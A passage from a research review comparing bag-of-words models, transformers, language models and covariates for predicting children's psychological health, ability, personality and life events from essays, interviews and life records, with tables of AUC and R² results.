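| Characteristic at age 11 | Bag of words | BERT | MentalBERT | Other covariates |
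|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.583 |
| Low cognitive ability | 0.827 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.723 |
| High internalising score | 0.658 | 0.682 | 0.693 | 0.742 |
| High externalising score | 0.623 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.769 |

The transformers led by 0.037 on ability and by 0.07 or more on externalising behaviour. These figures come from one run per model, and Kua and colleagues didn't test the differences for significance.

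Both leads could come entirely from reading more of the detail in the text. The transcribers kept the children's spelling and punctuation, but the bag-of-words model left out punctuation, common words such as "the", and any word that appeared in only one essay, so it couldn't use an unusual misspelling. A transformer breaks an unfamiliar word into fragments and can learn that odd fragments are associated with low ability. Adding the number of spelling errors and the average sentence length to the word counts would show how much of the lead remains.

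The essays also gave models little material in which to find patterns. They averaged 201 words, and the children were describing an imagined future, so many wouldn't have mentioned anything troubling them. Kua and colleagues think that more text per child, or a question that prompts children to write about distress, might bring the accuracy of text models closer to that of the covariates.

Their results come from one British cohort. The data licence forbids sending the essays to an outside service, so they could test only models that run on their own computers. They didn't fine-tune the four generative models. Larger or fine-tuned generative models could do better on the same essays.

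### Other predictions from the same essays

In 2018, before BERT existed, teams at a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology competed to predict the children's current and later psychological health from these essays. Çağrı Çöltekin and Taraka Rama won with ridge regression, an additive method that shrinks its weights to limit overfitting. Kua and colleagues recount that most entries predicted later health less accurately than a baseline of sex and social class, and that every entry did worse than a baseline that also included the teachers' behaviour ratings. Transformers have changed that result very little in the eight years since.

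The essays predict other outcomes much better. In *Large language models predict cognition and education ...*, Wolfram (2025) compared them with teachers' assessments and with scores based on the participants' genes. The table gives R² for people whose data were not used in fitting.

| Outcome | Essay | Teacher | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ability at 11 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| General cognitive ability at 11 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
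| Highest education by 33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Externalising behaviour at 16 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Internalising behaviour at 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

For education, combining all three sources raised R² to 0.38. A model based on family background, similar to the simple baseline in the Fragile Families Challenge, reached 0.18.

These results fit Kua's. Essays reveal a lot about ability and much less about behaviour. An essay is also a sample of that ability, since children who read well tend to write with a wider vocabulary and fewer mistakes. One measure of vocabulary variety was among the cues Wolfram's method selected most often, in 96.6% of the models. All of this could be true even if the meaning of one remark never depended on another.

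Wolfram reports one result that could point to interactions. He turned each essay into an embedding and several hundred measures of vocabulary, sentiment, readability and errors, then predicted the outcomes with an ensemble that included linear regression, decision trees and a small neural network. A linear model did about as well as the ensemble when predicting from the teachers' assessments or the genetic scores, but the ensemble did significantly better when predicting from the essays.

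The ensemble could have gained from interactions between text features, from curved effects, or from averaging several methods. Averaging would help most where overfitting is worst, and a plain regression on a large set of text features overfits more easily than one on 22 teacher variables. Linear regression and random forests, which average many decision trees, received the most weight in the ensemble.

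Shanquan Chen and colleagues reported in 2026 that adding embeddings of these essays to other risk factors improved predictions of behaviour problems at age 11. The children also wrote the essays at 11, which makes the task easier than Kua's. The improvement shows that the essays contained information the other risk factors lacked, but a single cue could account for it. Rasmus Wibaek and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned transformers to predict body mass index at 33, but covariates predicted it better.

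### Children talking about stressful events

*Natural Language Processing of Youth Speech Predicts Psychopathology Across Adolescence* (Antonacci et al., 2026) found that language did improve long-range predictions. The researchers interviewed 204 children aged 9 to 13 about stressful experiences such as accidents, illnesses, deaths and family separations, and followed them for up to six years. A baseline combining demographic facts with experts' ratings of how severe each child's stress had been explained 7.0% of the variance in later internalising problems, while language features explained 16.2%. The researchers tested these models on children whose data had not been used to fit them.

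They turned the interviews into numbers in four ways. The first used a ready-made dictionary to count words in psychological categories, such as emotion words. The second scored individual words, as Kua's bag-of-words model did. The third found topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. Only the fourth used a transformer, RoBERTa, to produce an embedding of each sentence. The table gives AUCs for predicting later diagnoses of a mood or anxiety disorder, which about 41 of the children received.

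| Cues | AUC |
|---|---|
| Demographics and stress severity | 0.704 |
| The same plus dictionary categories | 0.732 |
| The same plus word scores | 0.735 |
| The same plus topics | 0.709 |
| The same plus RoBERTa embeddings | 0.729 |

The differences in AUC are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the baseline runs from 0.616 to 0.785, and the other intervals are about as wide. Antonacci and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the same 204 children. Adding cues usually raises AUC a little among the cases used for fitting.

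Word counts added as much as the transformer did, so any gain from the language features more likely came from reading the interviews than from interactions between cues. The baseline reduced each interview to one severity rating, and the language models recovered information that the rating left out. Antonacci gave much the same reason for doing the study, describing in Stanford University's (2026) account of the research how much the team was losing "by reducing these clinical interviews to a single number".

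According to Stanford University, all four methods indicated that linguistic style is predictive. In the word scores, for instance, the main dimension consisted of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions. A child's use of these words may well reveal something that an expert listening for stressful events would miss, but a formula can count them and add the count to its other cues.

Several things could explain why this result differs from Kua's null result. Antonacci's team recorded children talking about real stress rather than an imagined future. Their baseline also lacked the teacher ratings of behaviour that Kua's included, which left more room for language to improve the predictions. And 204 children is a small sample for estimating a gain.

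Antonacci and colleagues also used the weights they had fitted to RoBERTa's embeddings to score every sentence in the interviews. The sentences with the highest predicted risk include descriptions of fights and of being ignored, while those with the lowest include "Gymnastics, dance." A sentence's score doesn't depend on the rest of the interview. If a child's overall prediction is an average of these scores, the model can use context within a sentence but can't connect one part of the story with another.

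Some of the sentences appear to come from the interviewer. "Okay, and what happened?" is among the hundred with the highest risk, probably because interviewers ask it just after a child reports something bad. A model can learn from such a question without understanding the child's answer.

### Personality from life-story interviews

Longer narratives give a model more details to connect. In *Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models*, Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2025) used interviews averaging about 2,500 words, in which 1,408 people aged 55 to 64 in the St. Louis area described their lives since age 18 in four chapters. The researchers used these interviews to predict participants' scores on a 240-item self-report personality questionnaire.

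RoBERTa can read only 512 tokens at a time, so Hussain and colleagues divided each interview into overlapping windows and fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict personality from a single window. They then tried several ways of combining the windows. The simplest took the median of the separate predictions. Another averaged the windows' embeddings, which discards their order, and passed the average through a small network. They recommend a recurrent network, which reads the embeddings in order, updates a running summary at each step, and learns how much weight to give each window. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on whole interviews. The table gives R² on interviews not used for training.

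| Trait | Median of windows | Average embedding | Recurrent network | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neuroticism | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.52 | −0.21 |

The recurrent network and the average-embedding method used the same embeddings from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so the difference between them can't come from how well RoBERTa encoded each window. This comparison therefore comes closer than the others to testing how a model combines distant parts of a life story. The recurrent network's advantage was large, between 0.16 and 0.37.

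The recurrent network's advantage may come from giving most of the weight to one revealing window rather than from connecting events. An average dilutes that window with everything else the person talked about. Picking out the passage where someone describes their temper is closer to finding a cue than to combining cues.

The gain may also be smaller than it appears. An R² of 0.52 means that the predictions correlated at about 0.72 with questionnaire scores, yet the same embeddings gave much weaker predictions in every other arrangement. When Hussain and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a small transformer that also received the windows in order, R² was only between 0.10 and 0.20. If the order of a life story were so informative, one might expect the transformer to have predicted better.

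At least one of the published figures must be wrong. The personality scores seem to be standardized, so the squared error and R² should add up to about 1, and for the recommended method they do. But one of the alternative versions has a squared error of 0.5 and an R² of 0.02 for extraversion, which add up to only 0.52. The results tables also lack a bag-of-words model and a baseline built from facts such as sex and education. The gain is worth trying to replicate, but it isn't yet good evidence of configural skill.

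Llama's scores were negative. A model that learned nothing could score zero by always predicting the average, so Llama's fine-tuning probably went wrong, and the result is weak evidence about what a language model can learn from a whole interview.

### Life histories written as records

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, used more structured life stories. They turned survey records of about 65,000 people in Germany into a dated list of events for each person, such as finishing school, starting an apprenticeship, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. They then fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion weights, on tasks such as predicting a person's next life event and the age at which it would happen.

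| Model | Next event right | Event and age right |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| XGBoost | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% |

The people in these records aren't describing themselves, so there is no tone or style to pick up, and a gain is less likely to come from reading than with essays. XGBoost beat logistic regression by 5.3 percentage points, which suggests interactions or curved effects matter for predicting the next event. LifeSentence added another 3.4 points.

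LifeSentence's lead over XGBoost was much larger for timing. It predicted both the event and the age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. That is about 2.4 times as often, although the abstract calls the improvement threefold. When LifeSentence predicted the right event, it also predicted the right age 57% of the time, compared with 26% for XGBoost. Part of this difference could depend on how each method chooses an age. Suppose an event usually happens either this year or four years from now. A method that predicts the average will choose two years from now and almost never be exactly right, while a method that picks the most likely year will often be right.

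The transformer trained from scratch was worse than logistic regression at predicting the next event, even though it can represent interactions. LifeSentence had the advantage of being built on Mistral, which had already learned from ordinary text that, for example, apprenticeships are related to vocational certificates. Such knowledge can improve a prediction based only on the latest event. For instance, the start of military service is almost always followed by its end.

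Liu and colleagues identify one interaction that LifeSentence learned, in which the effect of having a child on moving to part-time work depended on the person's sex. Women were more likely than men to make this move after having a child, both in the real records and in the lives that LifeSentence generated. Liu and colleagues don't report how much this interaction improved the model's accuracy.

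LifeSentence also had to find an event inserted into a person's history from the general pool, and it did so 93.9% of the time. The inserted events were ordinary on their own, so the model must have compared them with something else in the history. In some cases, the person's age at the time may have been enough to identify the inserted event. This task tests whether a model can recognize a coherent biography, which is different from predicting how a life will turn out.

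### Depression ratings that depend on the model

Other researchers ask language models to judge how a person is feeling now. In an early example, *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (2023), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave Google's Med-PaLM 2 transcripts of 145 interviews and asked it to estimate each person's depression questionnaire score. Its zero-shot estimates correlated 0.55 with the actual scores and put 80% of people on the correct side of the usual cutoff. The researchers compared these results with published figures for human raters but not with a simple text model, so we can't tell from their study how much of the accuracy depended on context.

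A single test like this also can't show how much the result depends on the choice of model and prompt. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompt wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters. Each rated the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared the ratings with the participants' own answers to the PHQ-8, a questionnaire scored by adding up ratings of eight depressive symptoms.

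The median AUC was 0.75, but individual raters' AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in summed symptom ratings, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews, and the main findings held.

Much of the disagreement came from how severely each model rated everyone. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had nearly identical AUCs, 0.81 and 0.80, but Qwen flagged 24 of every 100 people and Mistral flagged 80. Two models may use the same cues with the same weights even if one scores everyone two points higher.

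To remove these differences in severity, Lin had each rater select the same number of people. Pairs of raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 still disagreed on an average of 18% of participants. Apart from some noise, this disagreement must come from differences in which cues the raters used, how they weighted them or how they combined them. A pattern found in one model's judgments may therefore be absent from another's, even if the two are equally accurate.

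In prompts that asked for answers as letters, reversing the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" also changed 21% of the selections. An interaction found with only one answer format could therefore be an artefact of that format.

Lin also compared adding up cues with judging the whole. Some raters scored each of the eight symptoms, and Lin summed the scores, while others gave one overall score. The median AUC was 0.78 for both, so the models' overall judgments had no visible advantage over the sum of their own symptom ratings. Because the sum used no weights fitted to known outcomes, it had no unfair advantage.

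The PHQ-8 score is a sum of eight symptom ratings. A judge who rated each symptom accurately could do no better than to add the ratings, so patterns among cues can add almost nothing to predictions of the total. A later diagnosis or hospital admission would be a fairer test, because neither is a sum of questionnaire ratings.

Some of the accuracy came from simple cues. When Lin gave the models only the interviewer's side of the conversation, their median AUC was 0.59, presumably because interviewers ask different follow-up questions when someone reports problems. The raters also flagged talkative people more often than those people's questionnaire scores would predict.

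### Leading models and patterns within a story

None of these studies used a leading 2026 model to make the predictions. Kua's largest model had 32 billion weights, LifeSentence is built on one with 24 billion, and Lin used only open models. Wolfram used embeddings from earlier OpenAI systems. Size may matter, since larger models in Lin's study ranked patients more accurately, with a correlation of 0.82 between a model's size and its median AUC.

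Privacy is one obstacle, because developers usually offer their most capable models only as hosted services, and people's accounts of their own lives are often too sensitive to send to one. Some institutions have arrangements that allow them to send such data. Antonacci's team, for example, used a secure version of GPT-4o to clean up its interview transcripts, though not to make predictions.

These studies also didn't isolate the accuracy gained from interactions between cues within a narrative. None of them changed one remark in a story to see whether another remark then had less effect on the prediction, or compared a model's predictions with those of an additive version of the same model.

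Such a test would also need many people who develop the outcome. In Kua's test set, the covariates had an AUC 0.041 higher than the best further-trained transformer, but with 99 people above the threshold, the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). A sample of that size would probably miss a gain from context of 0.01 or 0.02.
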